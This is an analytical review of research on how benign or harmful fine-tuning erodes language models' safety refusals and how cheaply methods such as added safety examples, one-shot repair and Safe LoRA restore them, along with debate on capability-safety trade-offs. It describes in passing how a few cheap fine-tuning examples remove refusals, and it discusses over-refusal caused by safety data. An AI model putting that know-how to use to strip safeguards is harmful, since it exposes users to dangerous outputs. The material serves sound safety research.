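# What the cheap restoration of safety after fine-tuning shows about why it was lost

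## Fine-tuning, lost refusals and the argument from cheap repair

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it a task or a style. Companies fine-tune chat models to write database queries, summarise conversations or answer in the manner of their own help desk. Researchers have known since 2023 that a fine-tuned model often starts to answer some of the harmful requests it used to decline, even when the new data contain no harmful material. In many experiments, a handful of extra training examples (in one study a single example) brings the refusals back, and the model keeps its new skill.

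Researchers disagree about what the easy restoration of safety after fine-tuning shows. Some conclude that capability and safety do not really compete, and that better training would have avoided the loss. Others think the refusals were superficial to begin with, or that the repair still has a real downside that the tests have missed. Understanding the dispute requires knowing what fine-tuning does to a model and how researchers count refusals.

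### How a chat model is made and changed

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably give useful replies. Instruction tuning teaches it to do so by training it on requests paired with good replies. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers add safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a safe reply, or they ask people to compare candidate replies and reward the model for the kind that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set the pattern for training on preferences, using GPT-3.

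All training after pretraining is fine-tuning in the broad sense. The training that later weakens refusals is therefore the same kind that produced them, but with different data and usually far less of it.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the operation down as follows. Each training example i has a system prompt sᵢ (the developer's standing instructions), a user's message uᵢ and a target reply aᵢ. Call the model's weights θ. Fine-tuning searches for a change Δθ that minimises

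−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

which is to say, a change that makes the target replies as probable as possible. In benign fine-tuning, where the data contain no harmful material, no term in that sum concerns harmful requests. Suppose one change to the weights teaches the task and spoils the refusals, while another teaches the task equally well and spares them. The formula gives both the same score. Much of the dispute is about whether changes of the sparing kind exist, and how easy they are to reach.

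In full fine-tuning every weight can move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. For a square matrix of 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 16 adjusts 131,072, less than 1% as many. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough to learn a task. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Anyone who has kept BA can subtract it to recover that model, including its refusals, but this also removes the skill learned in fine-tuning.

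The interesting problem is to keep the skill a model gains from fine-tuning without the damage to its refusals. Preservation means keeping the refusals during fine-tuning, or preparing the model beforehand so that they survive it. Restoration, or repair, means bringing them back afterwards. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) count more than thirty methods in this literature. Some patch the weights after fine-tuning, some constrain the fine-tuning while it runs, some train harmful behaviour away, and some steer the model's internal activity as it writes. They complain, with some justification, that a typical method comes with its own damaged model, scoring and baselines, which makes it hard to tell which method works best.

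### Counting refusals

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The word "attack" is a holdover from security research, and often the request is just a plain question. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, define it as

ASR(θ) = (1/|H|) Σ 1[Judge(reply to x) = unsafe], summed over every request x in H

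where H is the set of harmful requests and the bracket counts 1 for each reply that the judge marks unsafe and 0 for the rest. Lower is safer.

The formula doesn't specify which requests go into H or who judges the replies. Guo and colleagues took their requests from Qi and colleagues' set, which has 30 requests for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited. The judge is usually another language model. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s in their "harmfulness rate", a strict form of ASR. Guo and colleagues had a smaller OpenAI model label each reply safe or unsafe. Two models that each score 20% in different studies may therefore not be equally safe.

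The judge can also be plainly wrong. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on tasks that included multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. Some of the models then answered harmful questions with single letters too, and Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, marked many of those letters unsafe. A model that answers "B" to a request for malware has become useless rather than unsafe. The paper also found that, for models that replied in ordinary text, Llama Guard's verdicts did not match those of a classifier trained to recognise refusals.

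Another weakness is that a model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero. Researchers must therefore separately count over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. Seth and colleagues average refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests and exclude refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding ones, so that indiscriminate refusal cannot raise the safety score.

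### The 2023 result

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models that were then current, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten examples raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred raised it to 80.0%. Few would have guessed that ten examples were enough, though it is perhaps unsurprising that a model trained on harmful replies gives harmful replies.

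More surprisingly, benign data also made the models less safe. One pass over Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions and replies, raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Dolly, a similar collection, did somewhat less damage. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse, an early hint that how a model is trained matters as well as the data.

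Qi and colleagues also tried mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data. With 250, 500 and 1,000 of them, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, well above the 5.5% it started from. Some later work has repaired the damage from benign fine-tuning with far fewer examples. Guo and colleagues raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4% by full fine-tuning on only 100 Alpaca examples. In both of the model families they studied, ten safety examples were enough to reverse the damage from a run of that size and bring the rate to 0%. The order of training may account for some of the difference, because Qi and colleagues mixed the safety examples with the task data, while Guo and colleagues trained on them last.

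### The argument from cheap repair

The loss of refusals interests people beyond those who fine-tune models because it resembles a prediction about much more powerful systems. In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". He thought good capabilities form "something like an attractor well" because many kinds of training lead to the same ways of thinking accurately, and he saw nothing comparable that would draw a system's aims toward those its makers intended. He therefore expected that when a system became capable enough to work far outside its training, its alignment would prove shallow and fail to carry over.

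Safety lost after task training looks like a small case of this. Fine-tuning a model on harmless material unintentionally removes its refusals, while its other abilities mostly survive. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1 on science questions and others on refusals, then fine-tuned all of them on the same number of Alpaca examples. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, while the attack success rate in the copies trained to refuse rose from 0% to between 59.6% and 85.7%. Safety seems to be more fragile, as one would expect from Soares's claim, though researchers dispute whether an experiment on this scale can test his claim at all.

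Cheap repair seems to point the other way. Set out in full, the argument is this:

1. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new task often raises its ASR.
2. A small intervention, such as a few safety examples or a constraint on the weight changes, brings ASR back to about the level of the original model.
3. The repaired model keeps nearly all of the new skill.
4. So (from 2 and 3) there is a model of the same size, not far from the fine-tuned one, that has both the skill and the safety.
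5. If skill and safety truly traded off, bringing back the safety would have cost a good part of the skill.
6. Therefore skill and safety do not truly trade off, and the loss was an avoidable accident of how the fine-tuning was done.

The first three premises can be tested by experiment, and step 4 follows from them if the tests of skill and safety are sound. The argument depends most on premise 5, which is easier to doubt. The fine-tuned model may fall well short of the best combination of skill and safety that its weights could hold. In that case, repair can restore safety without reducing skill until the model reaches that limit, so a repair with no loss of skill shows only that the model was still some way from it. The second half of the conclusion also doesn't follow, because it concerns the cause of the loss and the premises concern the remedy. A remedy can work without supplying something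 whose absence caused the problem, as aspirin does for headaches.

Premises 2 and 3 need numbers, and the numbers need a baseline. Let S be the score on the new task and A the ASR, each measured on the original model (safety-trained, before fine-tuning), the fine-tuned model and the repaired model. Then

Skill retained = (S repaired − S original) / (S fine-tuned − S original)

Safety recovered = (A fine-tuned − A repaired) / (A fine-tuned − A original)

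with the same test conditions throughout. A perfect repair scores 100% on both.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report the figures needed to calculate these. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on tasks that included school mathematics and summarizing chat conversations. They then trained each model for ten passes on a single safety example, which paired a question about how to bypass system security checks with a short refusal. The last two columns below apply the formulas to some of their results.

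| Model and task | ASR (%): original, fine-tuned, repaired | Task score: original, fine-tuned, repaired | Skill retained | Safety recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | 1.5, 30.9, 0.0 | 42.5, 71.3, 71.3 | 100% | 105% |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 23.6, 45.2, 18.5 | 39.5, 62.4, 62.4 | 100% | 124% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, summaries | 12.1, 33.9, 10.3 | 51.2, 73.9, 73.6 | 99% | 108% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 12.1, 14.5, 9.1 | 70.6, 80.9, 80.7 | 98% | 225% |

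These figures appear to support premises 2 and 3 strongly, but the measures are easy to misread. Safety recovered above 100% means that the repaired model refuses more of the harmful requests than the original did. That may be an improvement, or the model may now refuse more requests of every kind, and ASR can't distinguish between the two. The 225% in the last row results from dividing by a small number, since fine-tuning had raised ASR by only 2.4 points. Ratios like this should always be reported with the raw figures.

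Subtracting the original score matters just as much. If the repair had wiped out everything the mathematics model learned from fine-tuning, the model would still have scored 70.6, which is 87% of its fine-tuned score. That sounds like a modest loss, even though the skill retained would be zero. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) uses a related measure, knowledge retention, which is how much of what fine-tuning added survives the repair. The paper also combines utility and safety into one figure by taking their harmonic mean, so that a method cannot make up for a bad score on one with a good score on the other. A combined figure is useful for ranking methods, but separate scores are better for deciding whether skill and safety compete, because they show whether one falls as the other rises.

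### Four meanings of "trade-off"

People who say that capability and safety trade off, or that they do not, may have any of four claims in mind.

The strongest claim, incompatibility, is that no model of a given size can have both the full skill and the full safety. It concerns which settings of the weights exist, not how to find them. One model of that size with both would count against the claim for that skill and that standard of safety.

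A weaker claim is that safety falls by default, meaning that ordinary training for skill lowers safety when nothing is done to protect the refusals. This claim is about the training procedures that people actually use. It could be true even if a model with both skill and safety could be reached in two minutes, because someone would still have to do the two minutes of work. The cheap-repair argument assumes something like this in its first premise.

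The loss of ability that comes from restoring safety, or from training it in to begin with, is called the safety tax. An older term is "alignment tax", which *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies to the drop in performance on other language tasks that accompanies training on human preferences. The tax can be zero for one task and large for another. Measuring how much of the fine-tuned skill remains captures only part of it, because a repair might preserve that skill but reduce the model's general knowledge or make it refuse more harmless questions.

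The last claim, and the one Soares means, is that a model's safe behaviour does not keep up as the model grows more capable and meets situations unlike those in its training. The claim concerns systems that can master whole fields of science without specific training in them, and it could be true even if every present-day model were both skilled and safe, with no trade-off between the two.

The claims are loosely related, but evidence for or against one does not automatically apply to the others. The conclusion of the argument above, "Skill and safety do not truly trade off", could mean that any one of them is false. Much of the disagreement in this literature arises because readers misunderstand which claim an author is denying.

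### Three views of the loss

The founding paper by Qi and colleagues contains early forms of three competing explanations for the loss. They suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, as networks often forget old material when they learn new material, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might be in inherent tension. They also remarked that safety training seemed to make only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

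On the first view, the loss of safety is an avoidable side effect. Fine-tuning changes the weights more than the task requires, and the excess change damages earlier behaviour whatever the new data teach. Gentler training should prevent this damage, or a clean-up afterwards should remove it. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) offers suggestive evidence. Its method removes noise from the weight update, and although the settings were chosen on capability scores alone, it also recovered much of the lost safety in a Llama model.

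On one view, safety training gives a model only a shallow habit of refusing, so a little further training can remove the habit and a little more can restore it. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) attribute this fragility to stock refusal phrases, which models learn much as they learn any arbitrary fixed sentence.

Some hold that safety and task performance compete because the best weights for each are different, so that past some point, moving toward one means moving away from the other. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) develops a theory based on this view, in which the severity of the trade-off depends on factors such as how similar the safety data used in fine-tuning are to the original safety data. Anyone who takes this view must explain why so many repairs appear to restore safety without reducing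 task performance. They can answer that the tests did not measure the abilities that got worse, or that the competition is real but mild.

Surveys of the field tend to list these explanations side by side; *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), for instance, mentions both safety that reaches only the first few words of a reply and diverging optima for task and safety. Some of these explanations are compatible. The loss of safety can be an avoidable side effect of fine-tuning while refusals are also shallow, since the first explanation concerns the cause of the loss and the second the form of the safety. Guo and colleagues come close to holding both. They found that even the 100 Alpaca examples whose training signal conflicted least with safety drove ASR above 50%, and concluded that generic drift is enough to do serious harm. They also call the refusals partly a "shallow, output-level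 mechanism".

Shallow refusals can coexist with competition too, and this is what causes trouble for the argument from cheap repair. An invented example shows how much. Suppose that the loss comes either from generic disturbance or from competition, and that before seeing any repairs a reader gives each a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that cheap repair is likely if disturbance is the cause (probability 0.9) and fairly unlikely if competition is (0.3). The reader then learns that repair is cheap. By Bayes' rule,

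P(disturbance | cheap repair) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

which is a respectable shift. Now suppose that the refusals were shallow. A shallow habit is easy to put back whatever knocked it out, so cheap repair becomes likely under competition as well, say 0.8. The same sum gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53, and the reader has learned next to nothing about the cause.

A reader who also gives even odds to refusals being shallow should put the probability of cheap repair under competition at 0.55, halfway between 0.3 and 0.8. The probability of disturbance is then 0.62. Repeating the repair on ten more models would not help much, because if refusals are shallow in all of them, every repair will be cheap for the same reason.

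## The view that safety loss is avoidable, and the evidence from added safety examples

People who think the safety loss is avoidable largely accept the argument from how easily safety can be restored. They reason that if a few safety examples bring the refusals back and the model keeps its new skill, the refusals and the skill were never in conflict, and fine-tuning happened to end at unsafe weights when safe ones were close by.

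If this view is right, a little safety data should raise safety with almost no loss in task performance. Papers on recent repair methods report such results. *TRACE* (2026) learns a safety patch for models that have already been fine-tuned. It reports that two patched models reached nearly 100% safety across six benchmarks and performed about as well on their tasks as the unrepaired versions. The simplest evidence, though, comes from experiments that just add safety examples.

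### A few hundred examples among 20,000

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions, then trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixture with LoRA. The harmful requests in the safety examples came from a collection of attempts to provoke a chat model into bad replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote these requests as instructions and generated safe replies, which the researchers reviewed by hand.

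When fine-tuned without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness started to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000 (roughly 2% to 5% of the training mixture). General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the model scored 77.16 without safety examples and 77.09 with 2,000. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense, the scores were 79.65 and 79.33.

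Adding safety examples also led to over-refusal. With 2,000 of them, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of a set of harmless prompts such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The phrasing of the examples mattered too. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide...") more often than models trained to refuse instructions.

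The LLaMA and Falcon base models in this paper had never had safety training, so they had no refusals to lose. The paper therefore doesn't show that lost safety can be restored with little effort, though people often cite it as evidence of that. Its result is evidence that following instructions and being safe are compatible, at least for ordinary instructions and this modest standard of safety, since one small model did both. It doesn't show why fine-tuning removes refusals from a model that has them.

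### One example, ten passes

That requires models that once refused harmful requests and no longer do. Zhang and colleagues, whose *Safety at One Shot* supplied the earlier table of repairs after benign fine-tuning, also tested a harder case. They mixed 100 harmful questions and answers into the task data, so that fine-tuning taught the task and trained against refusal at the same time.

They chose the repair example by a two-level search. The candidates were 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, each with a refusal written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The inner level trains the fine-tuned model on whichever candidates the search has picked. The outer level scores the result and looks for the pick w that minimises

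KL(original ‖ repaired) on harmful requests + KL(fine-tuned ‖ repaired) on task requests + λ‖w‖²

Here w is a list of 256 zeros and ones that marks the chosen examples, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one model's reply probabilities differ from another's. The first term favors a repaired model that handles harmful requests as the original did. The second favors one that does the task as the fine-tuned model does. The last term stabilizes the search and has the same value for every choice of example once the number of examples is fixed at one.

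The search selected the question about bypassing system security checks, and ten passes of training on it make ten small updates. To test safety, they used a separately trained classifier to judge responses to Qi and colleagues' 330 requests, and GPT-4 to score responses to 520 requests from AdvBench. The table gives the results on the 330 requests after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, mixed with the 100 harmful examples.

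| Model | ASR (%): original, fine-tuned, repaired | GSM8K accuracy (%): original, fine-tuned, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5, 93.6, 0.0 | 76.7, 84.7, 84.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6, 97.0, 17.3 | 28.5, 51.2, 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1, 96.4, 10.0 | 70.6, 80.3, 80.2 |

The mixture eliminated almost all of Mistral's refusals. One safety example then recovered 109% of the lost safety, slightly more than the model had started with, while preserving 99.6% of its new skill. The original model had also answered some harmful requests, however, and the repaired one still answered about one in six.

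The repair also worked in harder tests. When the mathematics data contained 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100, the repair still lowered Llama's ASR from 98.8% to 0.0%. In another run, the researchers put the repair question itself into the fine-tuning data with a harmful answer, and one refusal of the same question still lowered Llama's ASR from 95.8% to 0.0%.

The fifth model, after Llama-2-7B-Chat and the three in the table, was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the researchers used ten, and the repair was not strictly one-shot. In the model fine-tuned on database queries, the repair lowered ASR from 12.4% to 0.0% and the task score from 100.0 to 99.8. The original model had already scored 97.5, so fine-tuning had added only 2.5 points, and the repair kept 92% of that gain.

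More importantly, the paper contains no benchmark of over-refusal, although every repaired model in the table refuses more than its original did and Bianchi and colleagues had shown that added safety examples can cause over-refusal. Also, when the researchers increased the number of safety examples, safety barely improved while task performance began to drop noticeably. They sensibly recommend using one example, but the drop is a difficulty for the claim that skill and safety never conflict. A defender of the avoidable-loss view can reasonably reply that training on refusals alone can disturb mathematical skill in the same generic way that training on mathematics disturbs refusals. If so, the drop is another avoidable side effect, and mixing in some task data should prevent it.

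### Why one example might be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain their result using the gradient, the direction in which a training example pushes the weights. They computed the gradient of the loss on a safety example and, for each weight matrix, split it into separate directions ranked by strength. The strongest 20 directions, out of thousands, carried 92% of the gradient's energy (its sum of squares) in Llama-3.1-8B, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen. The gradient is therefore approximately low-rank.

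They then compared the directions from a single general example with those from the average gradient over the whole candidate set. The overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across four models, where 1 is complete overlap. So one refusal moves the weights in much the same directions as 256 refusals. They add that these directions are nearly opposite to the gradients of harmful examples, so a small update can cancel a lot of damage.

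The low rank is less telling than it looks. The gradient of a weight matrix from one example is a sum with one term per token:

∇W = Σ δₜ xₜᵀ

where xₜ is the input to the matrix at token t and δₜ is the error signal at its output. Each term has rank one. An example of 40 tokens therefore cannot produce a gradient of rank higher than 40, whether it teaches a refusal or a recipe for soup. To show that refusals are special, one would have to compare them with equally short examples about something else, and the paper reports no such comparison.

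In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues measured gradients at the output layer of Llama-3-8B for the same harmful prompts with different target replies. The gradient size was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, and 7.3 for safe replies written for each prompt. Models also learned either fixed sentence almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. Perhaps one refusal is enough to restore safety because any stock sentence is easy to teach. *Safety at One Shot* prints the replies to only one harmful example in full, and they are consistent with this explanation. The original Llama declined to help with a bomb and explained that it was illegal and dangerous, while the repaired model curtly refused and told the user to follow safety guidelines, in nearly the same words as its single training example.

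The claim about opposite directions has weaker support, since no table or figure in *Safety at One Shot* reports the angle between the safety and harmful gradients. It also doesn't explain why the same repair works after benign fine-tuning, which produces no harmful gradients to oppose. Benign data can also pull against safety, but in one of Guo and colleagues' models, avoiding the examples that did so most lowered ASR only from 83.0% to 54.2%.

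The best support for the gradient account is an intervention. Instead of training on the safety example, the researchers added its k strongest directions straight to the damaged weights:

W ← W − αη Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ, summed over the first k directions

where uᵢ and vᵢ define direction i, σᵢ is its strength, η is the learning rate and α sets how hard to push. They report that 20 directions were enough to restore safety. The size of the push mattered a good deal. In Llama-2, ASR stayed fairly high with α below 0.8. Values from about 1.0 to 1.2 restored the refusals and left the task alone. Above 1.2 the model began to reject harmless requests and its task score fell quickly. Skill and safety get along inside that window, but it is not a wide one.

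The paper also proves a result about speed. Suppose the curvature of the loss is concentrated in about r directions, with ℓ its largest value, and suppose the gradient stays large wherever the loss is far from its minimum (a condition with a constant μ). Then the number of steps needed to bring the loss within ε of its minimum is at most of the order

r · (ℓ/μ) · log(initial excess loss / ε)

The number of weights does not appear in the theorem. This fits the experiments, in which Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered safety within ten passes. The theorem covers only the loss on the safety example, which explains why a model learns the refusal quickly. It does not explain why the model keeps its mathematical ability. That may be simply because ten small updates do not change the weights much.

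### When the choice of example matters

Later studies found that whether safety data work depends on their content, at least when researchers mix them into the task data. The view that safety loss is avoidable would be much stronger if any safety data worked.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, sorted Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples into four types, by whether the request was harmful and whether the reply refused. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples, adding 50 safety examples of one type each time. Refusals of harmful requests helped most. Their preferred method, behaviour-aware sampling, uses only these refusals and spreads them evenly over topics such as violence and fraud.

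With no safety data, the attack success rate (ASR) was roughly 58%. Adding 150 randomly chosen safety examples lowered it to 27.4%, and adding 150 chosen by behaviour-aware sampling lowered it to 20.4%. With 1,000 examples, the rates were 7.1% and 6.3%, so careful choice helps mainly when examples are scarce. Random choice reached 14.4% with 250 examples, and linear interpolation between its results at 150 and 250 suggests that about 200 random examples would match the 150 chosen by behaviour-aware sampling.

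A much larger effect appears in Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*. They fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, from mathematics to translation, and mixed in one safety example for every hundred task examples. Their method looks for what the model is missing. For a request with a given reply, they compute at each layer

s = cos(h, refusal centre) − cos(h, compliance centre)

where h is the model's internal activity at the end of the reply, the two centres are averages over 100 refusals and 100 harmful replies, and cos measures how closely two directions agree. They average s over the layers, then subtract the score of the model's own reply from the score of the safe reply in the dataset. A large difference means that the example teaches a refusal the model would not have produced unaided.

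The table shows ASR averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests. BeaverTails and Aegis are public safety datasets, and "balanced refusals" are examples chosen by Pham and colleagues' method.

| Safety data added (1%) | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
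| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama's ASR, but this doesn't refute the idea that a little safety data can fix the problem, because the random sample included harmful replies labeled as safe. In one of the examples that DataRx ranked lowest, the user asks about slipping an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe reply helps. Restricting the choice to balanced refusals removed most of the harm, though it still left Llama and Qwen slightly worse off than using no safety data. Even random examples from Aegis helped all three models, and selecting them with DataRx lowered Llama's ASR by only another 3 points. Most of the inconsistency between these results comes from bad data, and a smaller part comes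 from which good examples are chosen.

The same experiments may provide the best evidence for the avoidable-loss view. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Llama's accuracy stayed between 82.8% and 84.6% regardless of which safety data the researchers added or how they chose them, while its ASR ranged from 0.6% to 79.2%. Accuracy was therefore almost unrelated to safety over that range. The tables do not include the original model's accuracy, so we cannot calculate how much skill the model retained. However, when the researchers varied the share of safety data in mathematics training, lower ASR generally came with more over-refusal.

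Other work also suggests that the choice of safety examples matters. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, mix in 10% of synthetic safety data and oversample the requests that draw unsafe replies, because these make up less than a tenth of the synthetic set and random sampling would mostly miss them.

Using more examples does not guarantee a good repair either. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to give harmful answers, then tried to realign two of them, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, with hundreds of examples from two public preference datasets. This restored safety only partly, and one dataset worked better than the other. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, usually restored the most safety in Llama 3.1 but also notably reduced general ability. The most likely reason that hundreds of examples did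 worse than one is that the one was a clean refusal, whereas preference data contain many kinds of reply.

The order of training probably matters here as well, and it may help explain why Guo and colleagues could repair models with 10 or 50 examples. Pham and colleagues and the DataRx group mixed safety examples into the task data, while *Safety at One Shot* put its example last. No later training can undo the effect of an example that comes last, so the choice of example matters less. On a Llama-2 model that harmful data had driven to an ASR of 95.2%, Zhang and colleagues separately tried one refusal from each of the 11 categories. The worst, about malware, left ASR at 16.4%, and the average over the categories was 7.4%. Picking a category at random would therefore have recovered about 92% of the lost safety on average.

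### What belongs in the price

The one-example repair of Llama-2 took 0.02 GPU-hours, a little over a minute, while the other methods in the comparison took between 0.04 and 2.45 GPU-hours. The paper does not say whether the 0.02 GPU-hours include the search for the example. Trying all 256 candidates would take about five GPU-hours, plus the time to test each result.

Selecting safety examples adds little work in this case. One search served every open-weight model and every task, so the work per repair shrinks as its result is reused. The search may not even be needed, because two other vague refusals from the pool, one of them answering "How can I cause damage?", left the attack success rate at 0.0% and 0.3%. DataRx takes somewhat more work per repair, because its scores depend on the model and every candidate request has to be run through that model.

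Safety examples are also cheap when a plain refusal is the right reply. Pham and colleagues had a small OpenAI model rewrite about 3,000 harmful BeaverTails replies as refusals, for around $0.70. In specialist fields, safe replies may require expert judgement, which costs more. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes a two-level data selection method for medical models that starts from safety examples validated by clinicians.

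The largest item is the safety-trained original. The search in *Safety at One Shot* uses it directly, because the first term of its formula compares the repaired model with the original. More importantly, the repair seems to draw on what safety training left in the weights. The researchers gave the same example to Llama 3.1, Qwen and Mistral after many kinds of damage, and each model returned to roughly its own starting point. Llama ended at or near 0%, Qwen between 9% and 12%, and Mistral between about 15% and 23%. If the example were building refusals from nothing, there would be no obvious reason for the results to match the originals.

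Models without safety training appear to need more safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues needed hundreds to make such models substantially safer. When Pham and colleagues added 100 random safety examples to the training of each of two versions of Llama 3, the version without safety training scored 1.80 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, and the safety-trained version scored 0.83. But a Mistral model in the same comparison scored 0.72, even though Mistral models are not known for strict safety training.

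Whether to count the cost of training the original model depends on the purpose of the estimate. A company that has fine-tuned a model has already paid for the original, or got it free from Meta, so for that company the repair takes a minute and costs a few cents. Someone who wants to show that safety is cheap in general has to count the original training too. The repair's dependence on the original model is also evidence about why the refusals disappeared. It suggests that fine-tuning suppressed the refusals without erasing whatever produced them, which would support the view that the loss is avoidable.

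A direct comparison would make the evidence firmer. Bianchi and colleagues mixed their safety examples in with 20,000 others, while the one-shot repair came after the other training, so timing may partly explain why one method used hundreds of examples and the other used one. A fair test would train a chat model that never had safety training on the same single refusal for ten passes. If its ASR fell as far as Llama's did, Llama's original safety training would have contributed little to the repair. None of the four papers that supply most of the evidence here (*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, *Safety at One Shot*, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* and *DataRx*) reports such a test, though it would take only a few minutes.

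## Keeping refusals by constraining or correcting the weight changes

Training on safety examples teaches the model to refuse again, so the success of such a repair cannot show whether the old refusals survived fine-tuning. Methods that work directly on the weights can give better evidence, because some of them only undo part of the change that fine-tuning made. If the refusals then return and the model keeps its new skill, the part that was undone had caused the loss of refusals and was not needed for the task, as the avoidable-loss view predicts.

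Other methods in this family add weights that make refusal more likely, or prepare the model before fine-tuning. They show less about why safety was lost, even where they score better.

### Projecting the update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, described an early method of the deleting kind. It runs after LoRA fine-tuning has finished and needs no data and no further training. It does need an unaligned twin of the model, but the base version that Meta publishes alongside each Llama chat model will do. For each layer, the method subtracts one set of weights from the other:

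V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

V records what instruction tuning and safety training changed. Hsu and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning harms safety when its update ΔW departs from the directions in V. They therefore built a projection matrix

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

so that CΔW is the part of the update that lies within those directions. They then computed the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW. In layers where it falls below a threshold, CΔW replaces ΔW. The other layers keep their updates whole, because projecting everything would cost too much skill.

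A two-dimensional example shows how the rule works. Let V be the single column (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. C then has the rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36). The table shows C applied to three made-up updates, with a threshold of 0.35.

| Update ΔW | Projection CΔW | Similarity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1.6, 1.2) | 0.89 | stays (1, 2) |
| (−1, 2) | (0.32, 0.24) | 0.18 | becomes (0.32, 0.24) |
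| (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 | stays (−0.8, −0.6) |

The middle update keeps only 18% of its length. The update in the last row is the exact reverse of V and would undo the alignment training, yet it gets a perfect score and passes unchanged. The test catches only updates that leave the line of V, so it misses those that run backwards along it. If Safe LoRA works, most of the damage must lie off that line.

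The formula also has a problem when V is square and has an inverse, because C is then the identity matrix, which removes nothing. The matrices that the researchers adapted in Llama-2-7B are square. The paper's main results come from a substitute that is about 250 times faster to compute, VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. The substitute is not strictly a projection, because it weights each direction of the update by how strongly alignment training had changed the model in that direction, instead of keeping or removing the direction entirely.

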